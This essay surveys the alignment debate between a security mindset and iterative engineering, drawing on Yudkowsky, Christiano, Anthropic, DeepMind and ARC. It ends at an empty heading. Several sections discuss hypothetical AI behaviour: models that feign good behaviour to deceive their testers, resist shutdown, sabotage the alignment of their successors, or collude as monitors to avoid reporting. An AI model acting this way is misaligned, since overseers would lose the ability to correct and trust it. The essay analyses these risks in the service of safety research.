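# Security Mindset or Iterative Engineering: The Dispute over How to Approach AI Alignment

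## What a security mindset and iterative engineering each demand

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. The word "try" sets the subject apart from ordinary reliability. An AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. An AI that gives its overseers a convincing answer while knowing the answer to be wrong is misaligned. Both examples come from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the safety strategy of the AI company Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

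Researchers disagree about how to approach AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it needs the habits of computer security, mainly because he expects a "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that nobody could undo a sufficiently bad alignment failure. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, expects researchers to learn much of what they need through iterative engineering, which means building a system, observing its failures, fixing them and repeating. Many researchers at AI companies expect the same.

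### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

The phrase "security mindset" comes from the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he recalled opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send in for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could travel by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. He argued that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how to make it fail, and he suspected that this habit is harder to teach than cryptography. Some commenters objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, gave what seems the right answer, which is that engineers mostly plan for floods, lightning and excess loads, while a security professional plans for failures that somebody intelligent causes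 on purpose.

In November 2017, Yudkowsky divided Schneier's idea into two skills in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. Coral, a security professional, says that many programmers have "ordinary paranoia", which means they imagine particular attacks and block each one. The rarer skill, which a philanthropist named Amber suggests calling "deep security", is removing assumptions that a system's safety depends on, so that fewer can turn out false.

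Coral's example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest design keeps all the passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. The system's safety then depends on nobody being able to read that part of the disk, but the special code that guards it gets little use and may hide bugs. So Amber proposes encrypting the file. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so it must also store the key, and an intruder who has found a way to read the disk directly will probably get both the file and the key. Using seven keys in seven hiding places would hardly help, because an intruder who can read the first two can likely read the rest, and every new hiding place adds code that might contain the bug that lets the intruder in.

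The deeper solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the whole file gets nothing that the login screen will accept. Coral would still protect the file, in case someone secretly breaks the hash function, but the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

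Coral also suggests an exercise, with little confidence that it will work, which is writing down why you believe the system is safe and continuing until only plain facts are left. For example, the hope that "nobody can guess the password" would be replaced by two claims one can check, "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (as hard to guess as 50 coin flips) and "no attacker gets more than a trillion tries". Fifty coin flips have about 1.1 quadrillion outcomes, so a trillion guesses would hit a given password about once in 1,100 cases. The trillion limit is based on one try per second per connection, for less than a month, over fewer than 300,000 connections, which makes at most about 780 billion tries. A designer who doubts any of these figures knows where the design is weak.

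### Average-case and worst-case performance

Coral uses a calculation to explain why anyone should go to such lengths over unlikely events. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, of input per session. There are then 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10^2300. A computer that had received a billion random inputs per second since the universe began would have processed fewer than 10^27, and the chance that even one of them was bad would be below 10^-2273.

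This program is perfect for every practical purpose if judged by average-case performance, which is how a system behaves on typical inputs. It fails on worst-case performance, which is how a system behaves on the most damaging input that exists or that someone can find. Random testing will never reveal the difference, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. He may notice that the programmer set aside a fixed stretch of memory for some text and never checked the text's length. He then sends a text long enough to spill into the memory that determines which instructions run next.

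Amber concludes that the programmer has to outwit an adversary. Coral says this is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the adversary. If a program has no misbehaving inputs, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference. If it does have some, any process that selects for them, malicious or not, may find them, even in parts of the space of possibilities that the designer never imagined.

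Yudkowsky extends this argument to AI, where there may be no hacker. Training a neural network is a search through billions of adjustable numbers for settings that score well, and a capable AI also searches through possible plans. He argues that designers should never build an AI that runs a search that would hurt them if it found something, and then rely on it finding nothing. In one conversation, he proposed measuring how fast an AI improves itself and suspending it past some limit until a programmer checks its progress. The other person replied that such fast improvement seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed, because a good design is safe at any speed. For the same reason, he prefers an AI that waits for an operator to approve each new capability over one that an operator must stop in time.

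The same attitude explains his interest in small anomalies. MIRI's dialogue takes an example from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies sent email from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid would ask how likely anyone was to register the domain, but Coral would rather choose a design in which the answer doesn't matter. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, since a crash proves that their beliefs about the code are wrong.

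In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones and plans to think about security once it has a working prototype. Coral replies that security can't be added afterwards, because every component that an attacker can reach, directly or through other components, has to be robust. She estimates that a secure version of a novel system takes at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. She also says that hiring an outside adviser won't work, because the people in charge will negotiate down the adviser's recommendations. But Coral concedes that if software can't destroy anything important, fixing bugs as they turn up is probably the better use of limited resources. This narrows the dispute considerably, since she objects to working that way only when a failure would be very damaging.

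All of this describes a property that a safe AI should have and says little about how to get it. The password problem has a neat solution because cryptographers had already built one-way functions. Nobody has anything comparable for a large neural network. At the end of the dialogue Yudkowsky tries to write the kind of statement he wants, namely that training will only ever reach networks with certain properties and that no network with those properties works out how to kill its programmers. He admits that even this is still too close to a statement of hope. (Critics also doubt that computer security is the right field to borrow from in the first place.)

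### The case for learning by building

The AI companies' strategies start from a different worry, that researchers who reason without a system to study will prepare for the wrong problems. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic pointed out that theorists had long expected neural networks to get stuck in poor solutions during training, but this turned out not to be a serious obstacle. It also noted that adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network, came as a surprise. Anthropic concluded that safety methods need to be developed iteratively, and that much of the research needs the largest models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.

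Anthropic planned for a range of scenarios rather than guess how hard alignment is. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the company's work would mostly speed up the benefits of AI and reduce misuse. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it toward the answers they prefer. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in intermediate scenarios, where catastrophe is possible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the company's job would be to prove this and warn others.

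To use this portfolio well, Anthropic needs to know which scenario is real. It acknowledged that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes very hard tests could be safe, or it could be deceiving its testers. Anthropic thought interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, was the best hope of telling these apart, and called it a "big, risky bet". It also planned to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models, to study them where they could do little harm. A security professional would recognize the worry but might not agree with continuing to build in the meantime.

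Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind are closer to Yudkowsky's position than one might expect. Technology is usually made safe by releasing it in stages, watching for problems and responding to them, an approach they call "observe and mitigate". They reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, noting that Manhattan Project scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out igniting the atmosphere. Their own plan is iterative in a narrower sense. They want to test safeguards on each generation of models to find flawed assumptions before the next generation makes those flaws dangerous.

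Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" relies on what it calls approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Progress could still be very fast by the calendar, since AI may take over much of the research. The plan can tolerate a sudden improvement if it is modest, rare and confined to a narrow skill. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that made all human economic activity obsolete, the paper says, the plan would very likely have missed some major problem. The paper leaves superintelligence for later work. Yudkowsky would try to design out this sort of assumption, although the paper states it openly and gives evidence for it. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models to learn from their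 use, also works best if each model resembles the last.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a looser case in *Success without dignity* (2023). The title is a reply to "death with dignity", Yudkowsky's advice to a humanity he considered doomed. Karnofsky wrote that his picture "won't have security mindset, to say the least". He thought that AIs of roughly human level might be easy to align, or at least easy to keep in check with foreseeable measures: AI "watchdogs" that argue other AIs are dangerous, heavy adversarial testing, and training on a model's internal states. Each measure is imperfect but may still help prevent disaster. Developers could then put large numbers of such AIs to work on the harder problem of aligning superhuman systems. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of alignment hardly grew.

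Much of the disagreement is about alignment's current odds of success, which determine how much a modest improvement helps. In the sequel to the 2017 dialogue, Coral measures progress by how much it multiplies a project's odds. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to 1, which is still hopeless. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. Yudkowsky thinks alignment's odds are so low that modest improvements are almost useless, while Karnofsky thinks they are in a middle range where every improvement counts.

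Karnofsky returned to the question in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025. By then he worked at Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and the president, so he has a large financial stake in the company. He thought the world was handling AI about as badly as possible, but he had become more hopeful because researchers had had more than two years with models clever enough to show early versions of the problems and too weak to be uncontrollable. Some people had instead expected AI to go from animal-level intelligence to beyond human genius almost at once. 80,000 Hours summarized his view as roughly 50/50 odds of a good outcome if humanity stays reckless. He said he had tried and failed to understand the view behind the curve. It seemed to him to depend on an AI ruthlessly maximizing something, so that any error in its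 goals is fatal, whereas people have plenty of bad desires and mostly do useful work anyway. Speaking for himself, he said that a company like Anthropic could develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and gather evidence about the risks. He did not think this would be enough to make the risk low without government policy.

### How much layers help

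Both company strategies use defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single cause defeats all three, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

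Real safeguards presumably lie somewhere in between, and even a small shared weakness can greatly increase the chance that they all fail together. Suppose a common cause defeats all three layers in 1% of cases, and otherwise they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each layer's total at 10%. The joint failure rate is then about 1.07%, over ten times the independent figure. Seven more layers of the same kind would reduce it only to 1%, so at that point the developer should look for the common cause.

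In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined which of seven general conditions might defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three techniques that developers can easily apply to today's models, including RLHF, shared nearly all their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to feign good behavior, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it. Debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, had more complementary weaknesses. They still share one weakness, since both may fail if good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning, without experiments, and call them highly uncertain. They left out monitoring and other controls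 that operate after training, so their result applies more to combining training methods than to defense in depth as a whole.

Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with his example of seven hidden keys, and he adds a reason to distrust even the favorable number. A failure rate of 0.1% is an average. Someone who can make a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who can search for the weak spot needs fewer attempts. Coral gives the example of an amateur who applies twenty homemade ciphers in a row, sure that they can't all be breakable, and a National Security Agency intern who breaks them all in an afternoon. She accepts backups as long as they don't make the system harder to understand, but she demands one primary defense with a simple, solid argument for why it will hold.

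Shah and colleagues' first line of defense, which is something like a primary defense, is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge its answers and with training cases chosen to expose failures. They say this might suffice in principle, but that in practice "there will remain some holes". They also find very powerful AI plausible by 2030, so approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. They therefore add a second line of defense, on the assumption that the first has failed. They treat the model as an untrusted employee, limit what it can access, and use other systems to monitor what it does.

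This answers part of the objection about shared causes, because access controls do not depend on the model's good intentions. The objection applies more strongly to monitoring by other AIs. If the monitor is misaligned too, it may choose not to report what it sees, and Shah and colleagues say that any argument for safety through supervision has to address this kind of collusion. They also note that an aligned model would do its best to help align its successor, while a misaligned model might sabotage the work in ways that are hard to detect, even with safeguards in place. If companies mean to hand alignment research over to AI, they need the first line of defense, an aligned model, to work, which is close to what Coral was asking for.

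### From mathematical foundations to prosaic alignment

In the mid-2010s the people most worried about alignment were mostly doing mathematics. In MIRI's technical agenda of December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how an ideal agent should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, how it should make decisions, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They hoped to understand the problem in principle before anyone had to solve it in practice, the order that the 2017 dialogues recommend.

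Christiano proposed a different starting point in his November 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment". He argued that developers might build very powerful AI with methods like those of existing machine learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment research assumes they will. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of training from human preferences, the technique behind RLHF. As language models improved, most of the field moved to studying real systems. By 2023 Anthropic was describing RLHF as the foundation of much of its later safety work. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers can add to current training. They mention agent foundations, the descendant of MIRI's early agenda, as a longer-term bet worth someone pursuing.

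MIRI no longer offers AI companies a rival way to build safe AI, and mainly advises them to stop developing more capable general AI. In November 2018 it announced new research directions and said it would keep most of its results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that this effort had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it set the goal of an international halt to the development of more capable general AI. Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

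## Arguments over whether early failures can teach enough

Iterative engineering depends on failures that people survive and can learn from. In June 2022, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that AI will not provide enough of them. Christiano replied later that month. The two essays differ most on how much people can learn about strong AIs from weak ones, and researchers are still arguing over this.

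### Yudkowsky's argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks the problem is solvable, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work. He compares those ideas to a better activation function, the small formula that neural networks apply at every step. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmits training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better.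 He expects humanity to be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky discusses that first critical try in point 3 of his list. He grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weak AIs beforehand, and he thinks that with unlimited retries they would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound.

Points 10 to 14 explain why he expects the information from weak AIs to fall short. Developers usually train a model by running it, marking its outputs and adjusting it. They can't teach a model not to kill its operators by letting it try, so they have to train it where misbehavior does little harm. Its good behavior must then survive a large distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. Its abilities must survive the shift too, because nobody can rehearse a world-changing feat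 a million times. (Yudkowsky's usual example is building nanotechnology.)

Greater intelligence is itself such a shift. It gives an AI new options in the world and new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers patched in a weaker model may come back, and other problems will appear for the first time. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If this deception naturally arises about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, about half of the problems will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weak models. Yudkowsky grants that this helps, but only to the extent that they predict all the dangerous problems, manage to create them, and find fixes that still work when the real ones arrive. Some problems may also appear only when an AI has a real chance of overpowering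 its programmers, so tests on weaker models wouldn't reveal them.

The claim that nobody can retry after extinction is close to true by definition, but it doesn't limit how much people can learn beforehand. The argument depends on how much the dangerous conditions will differ from earlier ones, and Yudkowsky supports that part mostly with reasoning rather than evidence. His figure of "about half" follows from a guess about where deception falls in the order.

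### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AIs will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also thinks the world could become unrecognizable within years or even months of AI having a large impact, and that there may be no clear warning that everyone accepts. He agrees that many alignment projects don't address the key difficulties, and that beyond some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

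In iterative engineering, people usually fix their technology because its failures force them to. But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it until too late. He also thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

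Christiano accused Yudkowsky of often sliding between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first but denies the second. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they couldn't yet meet, and open theoretical questions. He concluded that because nothing forces people to solve these problems, the institutional problem is vastly harder, but that this has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. The distinction is useful because the science could be within reach and companies could still deploy dangerous AIs.

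Much of Christiano's optimism about the science comes from expecting gradual change. He argues that training selects for impressive performance, so an AI that hid its abilities while waiting for its chance would tend to lose out to one that used them. He therefore expects developers to have AIs that do slightly less impressive things before they have one that can invent nanotechnology. He also thinks alignment doesn't have to carry over in one drastic leap from low intelligence to high, since developers can keep training a model as it becomes more capable. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly, though he admits that this doesn't make the problem go away.

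He also answered two of Yudkowsky's points. The first was about rehearsing huge feats. He expects AIs to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large collaborative projects, much as people do. The second was about problems that appear late. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, humanity is lost regardless of what other problems would follow, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. This reply assumes that researchers can tell a real solution from an apparent one and will have time left for the other problems.

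Christiano concluded that nobody knows how hard alignment is, since society has put very little effort into it, and that Yudkowsky was far more confident than his arguments justified. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports eight researchers' views on each point. They largely agreed that some problems arise only in dangerous domains, though one added that people can create analogous examples earlier. They were split on whether many problems will stay hidden until AIs are dangerous. One asked why anyone would rely on good behavior carrying over to dangerous conditions instead of training for what people want under those conditions, which is close to Christiano's point about continuous training. The team noted that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much risk it implied.

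### Worst-case research at ARC

Christiano's own research seems oddly pessimistic compared with this reply. He wrote that it focuses on cases where almost every factor turns out badly, even though he thinks easier worlds account for a lot of humanity's chance of survival. This is partly because he thinks no current plan is likely to work without a lot of modification. If the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he argues, people will be much better off starting from something that could work on paper.

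His Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for such a plan with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". In ARC's December 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied the game to "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows even when they can't check. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know about the theft even though the video looks fine. The goal is to train a "reporter", an added component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

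1. The builder proposes a training method. People answer the question in cases where they can be sure, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers.
2. The breaker describes a way for it to fail. The reporter might learn to predict what a person watching the video would say. This earns a perfect score in training, where people were always right, but after a hidden theft the reporter would call the diamond safe.
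3. The builder changes the method. Simulating a person should take a lot of computation, so training could penalize slow reporters and favor one that simply looks up where the diamond is.
4. The breaker attacks the change. If the AI's picture of the world is complicated and alien enough, translating it into human terms could take more work than simulating a person, and the penalty would then favor the wrong reporter.

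Once the breaker describes a plausible way for a proposal to fail, the builder must try again. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, so a broken proposal might still work in practice. This is iterative engineering on paper, with a security professional's standard for what counts as a failure. A round can take minutes and needs no dangerous AI. The 2021 report ended without a method that survived every attack.

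Christiano left ARC in 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and ARC's remaining theorists have since worked on the more basic question of how to predict a neural network's behavior from its internal structure. By late 2025 they were working on small, simple networks, and their main goal was to estimate a network's average output more accurately than running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. Such methods might eventually expose rare, disastrous behavior that random testing would miss, and ARC still hoped to apply them to the reporter problem.

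### The sharp left turn

Christiano's picture of continuous training conflicts with the "sharp left turn" hypothesis. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities generalize far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but whose alignment does not.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ape ancestors hunger and a sex drive because these led them to leave more descendants. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms and kept enjoying good food instead of adopting reproduction as their goal. Yet they were also able to reach the Moon, which required rocket engineering that evolution had never selected for.

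Soares argues that an AI's abilities have what he calls an attractor. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and making useful plans, because a simple logical structure underlies them all, much as arithmetic underlies every correct way of counting apples. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals toward what people want. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, so clearer thinking would tend to make it less obedient. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI to accept shutdown in games, to leave the landscape alone in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy, but then the AI's abilities grow rapidly and it begins to deceive people to avoid shutdown.

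This hypothesis is hard to test. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against it. He also admitted that, inconveniently for his view, doubters will probably remain unconvinced until it is too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or perhaps seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he couldn't say which thresholds. Christiano thinks evolution is a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If careful breeders had selected people for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thinks people would probably have kept those traits throughout the current range of human behavior, though the process might break down somewhere far beyond it.

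In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), Vika Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind made the hypothesis more precise by splitting it into three claims: that an AI's abilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques which worked before will fail during this transition, and that people will be unable to step in. These claims don't require a sudden jump, since a gradual change could also be dangerous if people didn't notice it, or noticed but couldn't make progress in time. The researchers suggested that an AI that keeps notes or has a growing memory could learn outside the training process, and faster than training changes it, as human culture changes faster than human genes. They also suggested that a jump could happen if many skills depended on a single missing one, such as the AI's understanding of its own situation.

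In a follow-up, the DeepMind researchers considered giving an AI good goals before the turn. The AI would then have its own reason to preserve those goals, so it might not matter if the developers' techniques stopped working. The AI should have good goals before it understands its situation, because otherwise it may hide its bad ones. A commenter objected that things could go wrong even if the AI's goals never changed. Those goals might always have differed slightly from what people wanted, and the difference would matter only once the AI became much more capable.

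Yudkowsky had already argued about much of this with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. They soon reached what Ngo called a crux, whether AIs can help substantially with alignment before they are dangerous. Ngo thought an AI might become far better than people at mathematics, and perhaps at other sciences, without pursuing goals in the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that a system with a huge store of shallow patterns might safely prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. But he did not think alignment research was like that, because it involves writing AI code and modeling human psychology in detail. In his view, a system with one of these abilities would have the others too, just as anything that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He said he had not had much luck explaining why. Ngo later asked for impressive advance predictions, to help him tell a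 precise idea from an evocative metaphor.

Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety strategy, discussed the question with Yudkowsky that November, in a conversation MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Yudkowsky said he expects an AI's optimization to generalize and its corrigibility to fail, where corrigibility is roughly a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He based this partly on MIRI's failed attempts to describe an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. Christiano considers that failure weak evidence, because he thinks MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Shah expected AIs' shallow tricks to become deeper gradually, and he said he couldn't confidently call training on safe tasks either safe or unsafe. These conversations didn't settle whether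 a sharp left turn will happen, but they showed that the optimists accept the possibility and object to Yudkowsky's near certainty.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes offered a partial reconciliation between Soares's claim that capabilities generalize farther than alignment and the opposite claim. He attributed part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AIs will be and how closely people will supervise them, but he ended up mostly pessimistic.

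Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for combining two approaches in "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts from early 2022. He contrasted an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. Steinhardt had leaned toward engineering, but he came to think that the history of machine learning supports taking thought experiments seriously, because systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew. For example, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though its developers had trained it only to predict text. He also thought the philosophers underrated data, since empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far. Ngo drew on Steinhardt's point in *The alignment problem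 from a deep learning perspective* (2022), where he expected each phase of an AI's development to bring dynamics that the previous phases lacked. If Steinhardt is right, Christiano's gradual training is less reassuring than it sounds, because a smooth increase in scale can still produce new kinds of behavior.

### One critical try and many survivable ones

On May 4, 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the idea of the first critical try in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argued that many survivable trials can belong to one larger attempt that nobody can repeat. He complained that people keep responding as if he had claimed that nobody can learn anything from weaker AIs.

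Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929. The French had learned from the First World War, and they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would have left time to move troops into position. The Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France fell. France had fought many battles and tried many things, but together they made up one attempt at surviving the war. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Viking 1 and Mars Observer, two space probes that NASA lost despite careful preparation. On AI, he adds that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would be trustworthy with a billion dollars, because they can tell the difference.

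A commenter noted that the invasion was also a single attempt for Germany, and it succeeded. So having only one try raises the stakes, but the odds of success depend on how well earlier experience prepares people for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written in his 2024 essay on first critical tries that people still get to learn from failures that aren't existential, for example by catching an AI attempting to take over. He also distinguished a situation in which one AI could take over by itself from one in which many AIs could do so only by coordinating, a difference that matters for deciding when the critical try begins.

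Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in reply to the 2026 post that the dispute has to be quantitative. Most of the people Yudkowsky was criticizing accept that there will be a critical try, but they disagree with him about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over. Greenblatt saw nothing in the post that could determine how much. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed. He thinks every level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially change the overall probability. How much it changes depends on the time available, how well people use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones.

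A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on that similarity. Suppose AI passes through five levels of capability. The total risk is one minus the chance of getting through all five safely.

| Illustrative assumption | Risk at each level | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| People learn nothing | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 22.6% |
| Lessons halve the risk at each step | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.63%, 0.31% | 9.4% |
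| The lessons fail at the last level | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.63%, 50% | about 55% |

Up to the fourth level, nobody could tell the second row from the third, because the safety record and developers' reasons to trust their methods would be equally good in both. The risk at the last level doesn't have to reach 50% to undo their work, since anything above about 15% makes the total higher than in the first row, where people learned nothing. Marks's view resembles the second row, though he gave no figures, and Yudkowsky's resembles the third with a much higher risk at the last level.

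Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in the same discussion that there will be several critical tries, because each generation of AIs will help build the next before anyone has a general solution to alignment. Even two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, would give about a 56% chance of at least one failure. He put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race ahead with their current plans, and lower overall, since governments might agree on good rules. He also thought people could make some tries less dangerous. Realistic tests that an AI can't recognize as tests would make a try less like a first attempt, and monitoring that catches a misaligned AI in time would make it less critical. Another commenter doubted that catching a misaligned AI would help for long, expecting the company to carry on for fear that a competitor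 would catch up.

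## Comparisons with computer security, spaceflight and aviation

Nobody has yet run an AI that could overpower humanity, so both sides look for evidence in fields with a longer record of failures. Yudkowsky draws on computer security and spaceflight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the other side's best-known comparison, likening AI to the jet engine.

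### Whether alignment has an adversary

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, objected to the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He sees no reason why intuitions from security should carry over to machine learning, which tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. For example, swapping two neighboring layers of a trained network reduces its performance only slightly. In password security, by contrast, programmers normally add random text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and a salt added after hashing would be nearly useless. Researchers can also train a model on a task, record how its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) changed, and later subtract that change to make the model worse at the task. Pope adds that doubling the size of a network usually causes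 no trouble, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size would explode.

These examples show that networks tolerate many changes not designed to cause harm. That is evidence about average-case performance, while the argument for a security mindset concerns the worst case. Pope's better argument is that training has no adversary searching for the worst case. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt, and soon it blocks almost none. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, he argues, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Users do attack released models, but ChatGPT doesn't try to break its own rules. Pope adds that any person would act badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and that this doesn't make everyone misaligned. He judges an AI by whether it steers away from inputs that would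 corrupt it.

How reassuring the 99% is depends on what happens in the other 1%. If companies trained 20 highly capable AIs, and each had an independent 1% chance of wanting to seize power, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one such AI. Pope concedes that a bad enough alignment failure would create an intelligent adversary, but he doesn't think this possibility means today's work on training is adversarial. However, developers must find out whether the AI they have trained is an adversary, and an adversary would try to mislead them. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. A security mindset therefore seems clearly useful for testing a finished model, but less clearly useful for choosing a training method.

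### Access to a model's weights

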